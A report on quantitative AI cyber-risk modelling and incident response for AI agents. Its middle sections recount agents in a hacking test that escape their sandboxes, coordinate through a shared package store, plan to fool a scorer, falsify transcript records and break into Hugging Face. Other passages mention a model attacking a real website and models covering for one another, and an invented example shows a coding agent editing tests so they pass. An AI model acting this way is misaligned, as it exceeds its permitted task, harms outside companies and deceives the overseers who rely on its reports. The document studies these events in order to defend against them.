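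Murray and colleagues could compare the language model's estimates with the experts' only for the scenario that both had estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted that an AI that could solve harder tasks would help attackers less, which makes no sense because that AI could solve the easier tasks too.

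A single input can be very uncertain. The baseline had 10 criminal groups, and the language model's 90 per cent range for the number with late-2025 AI ran from about 4 to 58. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider comparisons safer, such as which step of an attack AI helps most.

### Many small questions or one large one

One reader who commented on SaferAI's summary doubted that splitting the problem up was worthwhile. They suggested describing an AI model to experts in full and asking them to estimate the annual damage directly. Experts could then allow for effects that the formula omits, such as criminals attacking more often when attacks pay well, or companies improving their defences after heavy losses.

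SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and may imagine different scenarios when they answer a broad one. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from. The reader answered that if experts agree on the details but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the details, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI conceded that it hadn't compared the two approaches and said it would like to use both.

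GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts on the overall risk from worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. When the experts assumed that AI with the relevant ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and defenders can't tell from an overall estimate which step of an attack to block.

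Using both approaches would probably be better than using either alone. A large gap between the direct and calculated estimates would be a reason to look for a missing factor.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which a model's hacking ability calls for extra safeguards. Many require a yes-or-no judgement based on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes replacing these judgements with probabilities from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of an AI's phishing messages.

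Suppose a company will delay a model if it is more likely than not to double the volume of phishing. Analysts give the model a 30 per cent chance of being able to write expert-level messages. They think phishing would then have a 60 per cent chance of doubling, compared with 20 per cent otherwise. These invented figures give an overall chance of:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

Testers then find that the model can write expert-level messages. The chance that phishing doubles rises to 60 per cent, and the company delays the model's release. Analysts can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its cause. If the company had released the model untested and phishing had doubled, the chance that the model had this ability would have risen from 30 per cent to 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 56 per cent.

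The test shows only whether the model has the ability. The 60 per cent figure, which determines whether the company crosses its threshold, is still a judgement. For phishing, their own example, Jackson and colleagues suggest combining tests of AI models, threat reports, past attack volumes and expert opinion. The evidence they cite includes an experiment in which automated, personalised phishing messages got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same share as messages written by human experts and far more than the 12 per cent for traditional attacks.

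SaferAI also draws its attack models as Bayesian networks, but it includes only the probabilities needed to calculate the chance of a successful attack. The networks therefore can't be used to reason backwards from one step to another.

| | FAIR simulation | SaferAI's attack models | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much could an organisation lose? | How much more harm could attackers do with AI? | Is the risk from AI intolerable? |
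| Main result | A range of annual losses | A range of annual harm, with and without AI | The probability of crossing a threshold |
| New evidence | Revised input ranges | Benchmark scores | Tests, incidents and expert opinion |
| Defences | Lower frequency, success or loss | Stay the same as AI improves | Separate nodes in the network |

The Southampton researchers dropped the Bayesian version of Spyderisk because large networks need so many probabilities. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that how much risk a society should tolerate can't be settled by calculation.

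### What the workshop left unresolved

The workshop paper from September 2026 is unusually frank about these problems. Its writers include the researchers who led the work on SaferAI's models and the threshold proposal, so many of the criticisms come from people who build such models. For the same reason, the paper is more likely to focus on how to improve risk models than on whether to use them at all.

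Their most basic objection is that FAIR, CVSS and similar schemes assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. An AI agent that attacks by itself doesn't fit this assumption, and neither does a beginner who gains new skills when a company releases a better model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis for Anthropic based on real attacks, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether technical sophistication still shows how dangerous an attacker is. SaferAI's scenarios sort attackers by skill and resources, so the same problem could affect them.

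Loss data are also scarce. Victims may keep attacks quiet, and reports of the same kind of harm can differ widely. Records of software flaws usually don't show whether AI helped an attacker, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage is due to AI. As more criminals use AI, researchers will have fewer attacks without it to use as a baseline.

Most models describe one attack against fixed defences, although both sides adapt within weeks. They also usually treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malicious software will probably be good at hiding it. This can make the worst outcomes look too unlikely. Suppose the risk is the product of two factors, and AI is equally likely to leave each one unchanged or raise it tenfold. The chance of a hundredfold rise in risk is one in four if the factors are independent, but one in two if they always move together.

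A modeller could add the connections between inputs, but ten inputs form 45 possible pairs, and somebody would have to estimate how strongly each pair is linked. Many participants doubted that the available data justify more complicated models.

The hardest problem is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern these researchers haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers an AI model, measure how much better they do on a task, and compare the result with the experts' estimate. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, measured how much AI helps people in this way. Such a study could correct the estimate for one step, but not the estimates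 of how many criminals there are or how much damage they would do.

### Why publish uncertain numbers

SaferAI replies that people can criticise and correct an explicit estimate. A critic can change an input and recalculate the harm, which a risk rating of "high" would not allow. For example, SaferAI assumes that 30 per cent of ransomware victims pay, but one survey put the share at 56 per cent. Using the survey's figure raises the harm per attack from $815,000 to $958,000, and the annual total by about 18 per cent. The critic can then see that this change affects the total much less than whether there are 4 criminal groups or 58.

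SaferAI compares its work with a 1975 study that estimated the probability of accidents at American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked the figures, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that worried regulators. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such events.

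The comparison supports publishing early estimates, but it doesn't show that estimates for AI will improve as those for reactors did. Engineers could study the same reactor design for decades, whereas the AI that SaferAI modelled as "current" was out of date within a year. SaferAI's risk models also hadn't been checked against real incidents when it published its summary. The case for publishing early therefore depends on somebody correcting the estimates. Workshop participants wanted modellers to record the evidence behind each assumption and to revise assumptions when a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack appears.

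They also suggested using several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but still show the same safeguard reducing it most, which is often all a defender needs to know. A regulator that wants to enforce a limit on total risk, however, has to rely on the estimate itself.

European regulation has made this a practical problem. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to model and estimate the large-scale risks of their most advanced AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes SaferAI's general method, cites the Code's emphasis on modelling. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and according to Jackson and colleagues, experts have not agreed on a definition either. One company could submit a written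 scenario and another a full simulation, and both could argue that they had met the requirement.

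## When the AI system is the source of the failure

The attack models described so far start with people who want to do harm, even if AI does part of the work. An AI agent can also break into a system or pay out money without anyone telling it to. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such events.

### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits can be stated or implicit, and can be policies, technical controls or security measures that define the agent's task or keep people in charge of the agent. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A control incident can happen while a company is developing, testing or using an agent, and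 it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

A *near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the retailer's refund agent pays out far more than its limit allows, that is a control incident, but if the payment software blocks the attempt, it is probably a near-miss. Near-misses are worth recording because the retailer can learn how the agent behaves before losing any money.

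In a cybersecurity incident, by contrast, the target is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent can take unauthorised actions, such as moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments, without breaking into any system. The retailer's excess refunds might leave every record accurate, private and available.

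If an agent follows an instruction that a fraudster hid in a product review, the agencies count its actions as instructed, because an adversary prompted them. They treat a deliberately backdoored model the same way. The retailer's response depends on whether the actions were instructed. If a review caused the refunds, the retailer should remove it, look for similar ones and limit what the agent reads. If nobody prompted the refunds, the retailer has to find out why the agent issued them and whether it would do so again. To tell which happened, the retailer needs a record of everything the agent had read.

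Instructions from other agents are harder to classify. Suppose the retailer's stock agent asks the refund agent to pay a supplier, and the refund agent exceeds its limit to do so. The request came from neither the operator nor an obvious adversary. Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, an investigator could reasonably treat the two as a single source. Otherwise, only the stock agent might count as acting without instruction.

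The practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although they may also apply to companies that only use such agents. The paper singles out unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Both kinds were involved in the best-documented control incident so far.

### The attack on Hugging Face

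In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the tests without the safeguards that block hacking in its products.

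ExploitGym unintentionally includes target programs that cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and its designers estimate that these make up 30 to 40 per cent of the total. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one agent began using the store as a message board. About 1,200 agents had joined in by 13 July.

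Within four hours, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the same title. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer they had imagined, and some searched for clues about it on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

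About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

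The event closely fits the agencies' definition. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The event was also a cybersecurity incident because the agents broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On 8 May an agent in training tried to get around a block on internet access and failed, which would probably be a near-miss under the October definitions. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, other agents had succeeded. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI fixed the flaw that the agents had used to take control of the store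 and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents got online through a different flaw the next day.

On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find signs that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues had tight limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The company agreed the questions with them, set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about an attack it had taken part in. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong,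 criticises OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The main events are still well supported, because OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same stolen credentials in separate investigations, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

Other companies have had similar problems. According to METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a program that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

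One group of cases at Anthropic is harder to classify. Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked a real company's website in four runs. If the task was to attack a simulated website, Claude was arguably following instructions and the people who set up the test had made the mistake. But the agencies also list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as a possible control incident. Investigators would have to decide whether the attack went beyond the task Claude was given.

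### Drawing the agents in a risk engine

Spyderisk has no class for an AI agent, so an analyst assessing OpenAI's test environment in advance would have to model the agents as something else, such as software to protect, staff who might be disloyal, or intruders. The comparison below applies the engine's published rules by hand.

#### The agent as an asset

The analyst draws each agent as an "Application Process", the class for ordinary running software, and links it to its sandbox and the package store. The engine then lists ways these assets could fail, such as malware in the sandbox or theft of the model's parameters. It would also list overload of the package store, which happened on 4 July.

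But this version would miss the attack on Hugging Face, because by default nothing harmful starts with the agent. Lowering the agent's reliability would not help much, because the chain of effects would lead to wrong test scores instead of a break-in.

The nearest alternative is a consequence called "loss of user trustworthiness", which means that someone untrusted has gained the right to use the process. If an analyst assumed this had already happened, the engine would probably find routes out of the sandbox. But the explanation would be wrong, and the engine might recommend better logins to keep strangers away from the agent.

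#### The agent as an untrusted insider

The analyst could instead give the agent the attributes of an employee. According to Phillips and colleagues, the default ratings assume that users are benevolent but not necessarily astute, so the analyst would lower the ratings, as for a disloyal employee. The table shows this approach for four of the six attributes of a person.

| Attribute | What the July agents did | Difficulty with the rating |
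|---|---|---|
| Astuteness (avoids insecure behaviour, spots deception) | Some signed their messages to prove who had sent them, but one acted on a signature without checking it | Copies of the same model behaved differently |
| Availability (is there to do the job) | Many ran for days | A high rating counts as good, but long runs gave the attack more time |
| Benevolence (has no unprovoked malicious motives) | Joined an attack they recognised as out of scope, mostly to learn about the scorer | Their motives were not malicious in the usual sense, but they still did harm |
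| Competence (does the job correctly even with faulty inputs) | Broke into well-defended systems, but tried to cheat on impossible tasks | They had great technical skill and still did the job wrongly |

If the analyst rated benevolence as low and drew the agents' access to the package store, the engine would flag misuse of that access. It could then trace routes from the store to other systems and recommend narrower permissions. This clearly improves on treating the agent as an asset, because the model now shows the harm starting with the agent.

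Some of the ratings would have the wrong effect, though, because a higher rating in Spyderisk can only make threats less likely. That is reasonable for loyal staff, since a skilled clerk who is always on shift makes fewer mistakes. But a disloyal clerk with the same skill and stamina can do more damage, and Spyderisk has no rule for this. The analyst would have to represent the agent's hacking skill by lowering the ratings of the software around it. Phillips and colleagues allow for this, since they suggest rating a program by how hard it would be for the expected attackers to exploit.

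The controls for insiders also fit AI systems poorly. The knowledge base includes controls for people, such as background checks, security training and identity cards. A company can test or retrain a model, but the engine includes no evidence about how well either would work.

The insider version would miss the message board unless the analyst had drawn the package store as something agents could write to and read from. It would also miss the effect of the number of agents, since one icon can represent ten or ten thousand.

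#### The agent as an outside attacker

In this version, the analyst assumes that a capable intruder already controls each sandbox, and lowers the rating of everything the agent can reach. Spyderisk treats the internet much the same way by default.

This approach gives the best warning of the July attack. The package store would stand out because it connected the sandboxes to other systems, and the engine would search for paths through it without information about anyone's motive. The approach also accurately describes Hugging Face's position, since the company faced a skilled attacker from the internet.

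But unlike an attacker, an AI agent has a legitimate job. OpenAI needed the agents' results to judge how capable its models were, and the retailer needs its refund agent to pay refunds. If the analyst rates everything the agent touches as "very low", the engine will report severe risks almost everywhere, and the retailer won't learn whether it is safer to let the agent pay £50 or £500. The engine would also produce the same result for an agent that breaks rules every day and one that has never broken any.

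An analyst could combine the last two versions by drawing the agent as an insider with its real permissions and rating the sandbox and package store as if a skilled attacker were inside. The engine would still have no basis for the benevolence rating.

### The case for the existing standards

The agents might not need a new kind of risk assessment. NIST's older guide already has categories for hostile insiders and accidents, and Spyderisk's library includes threats of both kinds. The official definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of security policy and acceptable-use policy as well as break-ins, so the retailer could write the refund limit into its security policy and treat any violation of that limit as an ordinary incident.

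The best argument for the existing standards is that least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, whatever its motive. If the payment software blocks any refund above £100, the retailer is protected from larger refunds whether the agent is following a fraudster's instructions, misreading a request or trying to clear its backlog too quickly. OpenAI drew much the same lesson from the events of July. It says least privilege, separated networks and strong authentication remain as vital as ever, but warns against relying fully on any one control.

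Many of the weaknesses in the July case were familiar. In May and June, agents across many tests shared one set of credentials for the package store. The agents found Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the public internet. Staff saw a warning sign and let the test continue. A good security audit could have found the shared credentials, and clearer rules for stopping a test might have prevented staff from letting it continue.

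Anthropic's August update gives some further support. The company used automated monitors to search the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, though without compromising any outside system. Security teams routinely deal with configuration mistakes. The cases in which Claude wrongly believed it was in a simulation all came from evaluations built by one outside partner, and security teams routinely check suppliers too.

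Ordinary engineering controls around a model also seem to have a strong effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it describes a possible reduction rather than an average.

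However, the software that enforces least privilege can have flaws. OpenAI closed one route through the package store in early July, and the agents found another within days. Thousands of agents that can search for flaws day and night may get past permissions that would stop almost any employee.

### What the standards leave out

#### Nobody can measure benevolence

An analyst who rates a newly released model has little evidence comparable to what an employer has about a clerk. The employer can't measure the clerk's benevolence directly either, but it can check references and past conduct and draw on long experience of staff fraud, and it knows that the clerk has a job to lose.

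A single rating would also have to cover several different motives. The July agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, as Greenblatt notes, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In other case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. These motives call for different safeguards. A retailer worried about an agent cheating to meet its targets could change the targets, but that would do nothing about an agent that covers up for another agent.

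Copies of one model can also make different choices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that declined to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious. An analyst who had watched only that agent might have rated all the copies highly.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would look for the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies that could be studied. But the agreed scope of the July investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which an analyst would most need to know to predict the next model's behaviour.

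#### Copies can act together

Security assessments usually assume that disloyal employees are rare and act independently. About 700 of 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack. If each agent's chance of joining had been one in a thousand, independent of the others, OpenAI could have expected about one attacker, and the chance of ten or more would have been less than one in a million.

The agents joined the attack because they were in contact with one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent took part. These agents were not representative of the tens of thousands running, since most were on the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Still, the finding shows that one agent's discovery can quickly change the behaviour of hundreds.

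The group could also do things that a single agent could not. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never see how the scorer works. Some agents ended their runs early, or risked failing their task, to send information about the scorer back to the others. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. But agents also overwrote one another's work, impersonated one another by accident and made confident predictions that were wrong. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the cooperation helped overall.

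An expert could represent part of this failure in an engine by writing a threat in which one untrustworthy agent makes others untrustworthy through a shared communication channel. Choosing the threat's likelihood would be harder. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, but nobody has established how much of their behavior that training explains.

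#### Tests can mislead in both directions

The obvious way to set the benevolence rating is to test the agent before using it, but the results depend on the test conditions. As OpenAI's hundredfold difference shows, a model tested without the usual safeguards may look far more dangerous than it is in the finished product, so the rating applies to the whole setup, not just the model. Claude attacked a real company's website after the evaluation had told it that it was in a simulation, so the attacks are weak evidence of what it would do if it knew that the website was real.

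The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In at least 96 of the July transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had planted false results, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, easy to spot and aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people. But anyone who rates an agent from its transcripts relies on those records being accurate. The retailer should compare the agent's reports with a source the agent can't change, such as the bank's record of refunds.

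#### Agents may find routes that nobody drew

A risk engine traces attacks along the links in its diagram. Nobody at OpenAI had intended the package store as a way for agents to communicate, so an analyst working from the design documents would not have drawn that link. The agents also took over an unrelated cloud customer's online workspace, which no diagram of OpenAI's systems would have included, and used it as a base for the attack.

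OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack routes that people may not notice when they assess each weakness separately. This partly supports using risk engines, because Spyderisk is good at combining small weaknesses. If an analyst had known that the agents could reach the internet through the package store, the engine could have derived much of the rest of the attack route. Human attackers also find unexpected routes, but thousands of agents can search at the same time and share what they find.

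The existing standards are therefore much better at limiting the damage an agent can do than at estimating how likely it is to try. The retailer can use a risk engine to decide which permissions to remove, since that advice holds whatever the agent's motive. It should be far more cautious about a likelihood calculated from a guess about the agent's benevolence. Hazard analysis doesn't need that guess because it starts from the harm.

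### What the ten practices add

The agencies built their practices on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and labelled many measures with the codes of the Framework outcomes they support. The table compares the ten practices with the Framework. The last column is a judgement about what changes when an agent is the source of the failure.

| Stage | Practice, in brief | Familiar part | What changes for agents |
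|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, restricted networks, secure engineering | Limits on contact between agents, written limits on the task |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Drills, criteria for declaring an incident | Severity scores for control incidents and near-misses |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | The Framework's Detect function | Unexpected activity may come from an authorised agent |
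| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Protection of security tools | The agent under observation may try to fool the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Ordinary investigation | Evidence includes the agent's transcripts, which it may have altered |
| Respond | 6. Reduce and shut down unwanted activity | Ordinary containment | Staff may have to stop many agents at once |
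| Recover | 7. Strengthen containment before restarting | Checks before restoring a system | The source of the incident goes back to work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Ordinary incident communication | The harm may lie outside computing |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Ordinary incident reporting | There may be no data breach to report |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Ordinary information sharing | Other companies may use similar models |

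Most of the practices are therefore familiar security work applied to a new source of failure. Limiting an agent's access falls under PR.AA-05, the Framework's outcome for managing permissions, and allowing it to contact only a fixed list of addresses falls under PR.IR-01, the outcome for protecting networks. A company with a good security programme could extend both practices to its agents without much new theory.

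The advice to give agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task has no such code. Conventional software doesn't need to be told to stay within its task. The July agents ignored an instruction to use only one flaw, so instructions can't replace technical limits. They are still useful afterwards, because an investigator can compare them with what the agent did.

Other measures apply familiar controls to a new kind of threat. The agencies tell companies to restrict communication between agents and to block any way for an agent to copy a model's parameters or run a model without monitoring. They also tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and flaws frequently. In a risk engine, that expectation would mean using the outside-attacker ratings for the sandbox by default, even when the agent has never misbehaved.

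The practice on readiness, which calls for clear criteria and severity scores for both control incidents and near-misses, might have made the most difference in July. If there had been a rule that any unauthorised contact between agents stops a test, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to decide on 27 June whether the message board was serious enough to stop one. Such a rule would also interrupt some harmless tests, but a needless pause does much less damage than a break-in at another company.

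The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work. They say only that severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and that some of the practices may apply only to more serious incidents. Until a common scale exists, each company has to write its own, so two companies could grade the same event differently. AIVSS can't serve as that scale because its scoring has to start from a software flaw.

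Near-misses will be especially hard to score. A scale based on harm would give zero to an agent that tried and failed to switch off the retailer's payment log, but a higher score to one that overpaid a customer by £5. One solution would be to rate the limit the agent tried to break separately from the damage it caused.

Another question for future work is how to use AI agents to test the defences of critical systems. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to break a company's controls before the company relies on them, but they would use AI systems only where actions outside the task couldn't harm critical systems. This caution is sensible because the Hugging Face attack began in a hacking test.

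NIST is also revising its more general advice. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes malfunctions and unintended actions, as well as attacks and misuse, among the incidents that organisations need to manage. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and to look at how companies collect evidence and share information.

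It also aims to clarify who is responsible for what among the companies that develop models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them. The retailer needs to know this because it rents its model. If its refund agent exceeds the limit, the retailer has the payment records, but only the developer can examine the model's training and would know whether other customers' agents had done the same.

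## Starting from hazards instead of attackers

The retailer can't calculate how likely its refund agent is to exceed its limit, but it knows which outcomes it wants to avoid, such as paying out money it doesn't owe. Hazard analysis starts from those outcomes and works back to the conditions that allow them. Safety engineers use it for aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, where serious accidents can happen without an attacker.

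### Safety as a problem of control

Several research groups have applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, to AI. STPA grew out of an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that, under this model, most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part.

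STPA treats a system as a set of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a person or a program. It issues commands, called control actions, and relies on feedback to know what is happening. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that nobody will accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and which feedback comes back.
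3. For each control action, ask whether it would be unsafe to leave it out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The controller might misjudge good feedback or trust bad feedback. A correct command might also fail to arrive, or have no effect.

An analyst can turn a hazard into a requirement by stating its opposite. The analyst doesn't have to find a flaw or a motive. As Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, an AI system can create a hazard while working exactly as trained.

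### A coding agent that edits the tests

Suppose a programmer at the retailer asks a coding agent to make the refund software pass all its tests. One test checks that a £40 return produces a £40 refund, but the software calculates £400. The agent changes the test to expect £400 instead of fixing the calculation. Every test passes, the programmer accepts the work, and customers start receiving ten times what they are owed.

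| Part of the analysis | In this invented case |
|---|---|
| Loss | The retailer pays out money it doesn't owe |
| Hazard | The agent can influence the tests that judge its own work |
| Controller | The coding agent, which controls the refund software |
| Unsafe action | The agent changes the test when the calculation is wrong |
| Faulty feedback | "All tests passed" shows that the software and the tests agree, not that refunds are correct |
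| Requirement | Someone other than the agent maintains the tests that decide whether to accept its work |

The programmer is a controller too, because they direct the agent and approve its changes. The same test result misled them both.

The hazard and the requirement are adapted from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), which analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company. The paper also lists requirements for when prevention fails. In the retailer's case, the software should detect an altered test and hold back the agent's work until someone has checked it. If wrong refunds have already gone out, the retailer should recheck every earlier change it accepted based on altered tests.

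Banning the agent from editing tests would be too strict, since some tests have to change when the returns policy does. The retailer could let the agent propose test changes and have a person approve them separately from the code.

A security threat list would be less help. MITRE ATLAS has no entry for this case because it covers attackers. An analyst could record a loss of integrity in the test file, but the usual threats behind that loss are intruders and careless staff. Controls for those threats, such as stronger logins, wouldn't stop an agent that has permission to edit the file. OWASP's "excessive agency" fits better, and an engineer applying least privilege might well remove the agent's access to the tests.

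That control would fail if the agent left the tests alone and instead added a line to the software that returns £40 whenever it receives the test order. The permissions would be correct and the test file intact, but real customers would still get £400. An analyst using STPA has a reason to look for this, because the feedback still measures the wrong thing. The retailer could respond by hiding some test orders from the agent.

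### What the analysis of an AI company found

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company they analyzed from public documents, mostly from AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human code review and some sandboxing, and looked for ways people could still lose control of the agent's changes. Their STPA covered eight hazards and seven control actions.

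One unsafe action was shutting down the agent too late. Even if the monitor detects the problem and the safety team makes the right decision, the alert could wait in a queue or the approval could take too long. OpenAI has reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing its internal coding agents, which is a long time for software that acts in seconds. Testing the model by itself can't reveal this problem, because it depends on the people and procedures around the model. The attack on Hugging Face was similar in that OpenAI's staff had traced a warning sign to the agents and let the test continue.

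The researchers also used two related methods. One checks whether an organisation's published plans assign every responsibility to someone. It showed that the public documents name an executive who can allow a model's internal use before a full audit, but nobody with equivalent authority to restrict it. The companies may have such a person without disclosing it.

The other method, FRAM, is used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. It revealed a slower version of the test-editing problem. A coding agent writes software and tests, staff accept them, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. Over months, the tests come to reflect the agent's judgement, including any recurring mistakes. Reviewers are also likely to read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the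 code is correct.

Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of a model's capabilities and tendencies would have missed these findings. Their argument about what such tests measure is convincing, but they didn't run the two approaches side by side, and they didn't have a company's internal data to check whether the problems occur in practice.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

STPA doesn't produce likelihoods. Nuclear engineers estimate them with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts into the chance of a serious accident. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from four kinds of "aspect".

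| Aspect | Meaning | For the retailer's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Plan a series of payments |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows that could enable harm | How payment checks work |
| Affordances | The inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act | Access to the payment software |
| Impact domains | Where the harm falls | The finances of customers and the retailer |

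The assessor takes one aspect at a time and asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. The assessor also considers harm from competence, such as an agent finding a way round the refund limit, and from incompetence, such as an agent confusing pounds with yen. Some of the worst cases combine the two, as when an agent plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

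Next, the assessor traces how harm could develop. Forward tracing starts with an aspect of the system, such as an agent's access to payments. The agent might split large refunds into small ones, each below the limit, until the retailer ran short of cash. Backward tracing starts with the cash shortage and works back to its causes. The agent would have had to make many wrong payments before anyone noticed, which is possible if staff check the accounts only once a week. The assessor could therefore propose a daily cap on total refunds, which would help whatever the agent's reason for overpaying.

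The method also lists ways harm can spread or grow between steps. Small harms can accumulate, and organisations that rely on similar models can fail together. Spyderisk's arithmetic leaves out both effects. However, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to estimate most effects on society from expert judgement, so the list is better for finding these effects than for measuring them.

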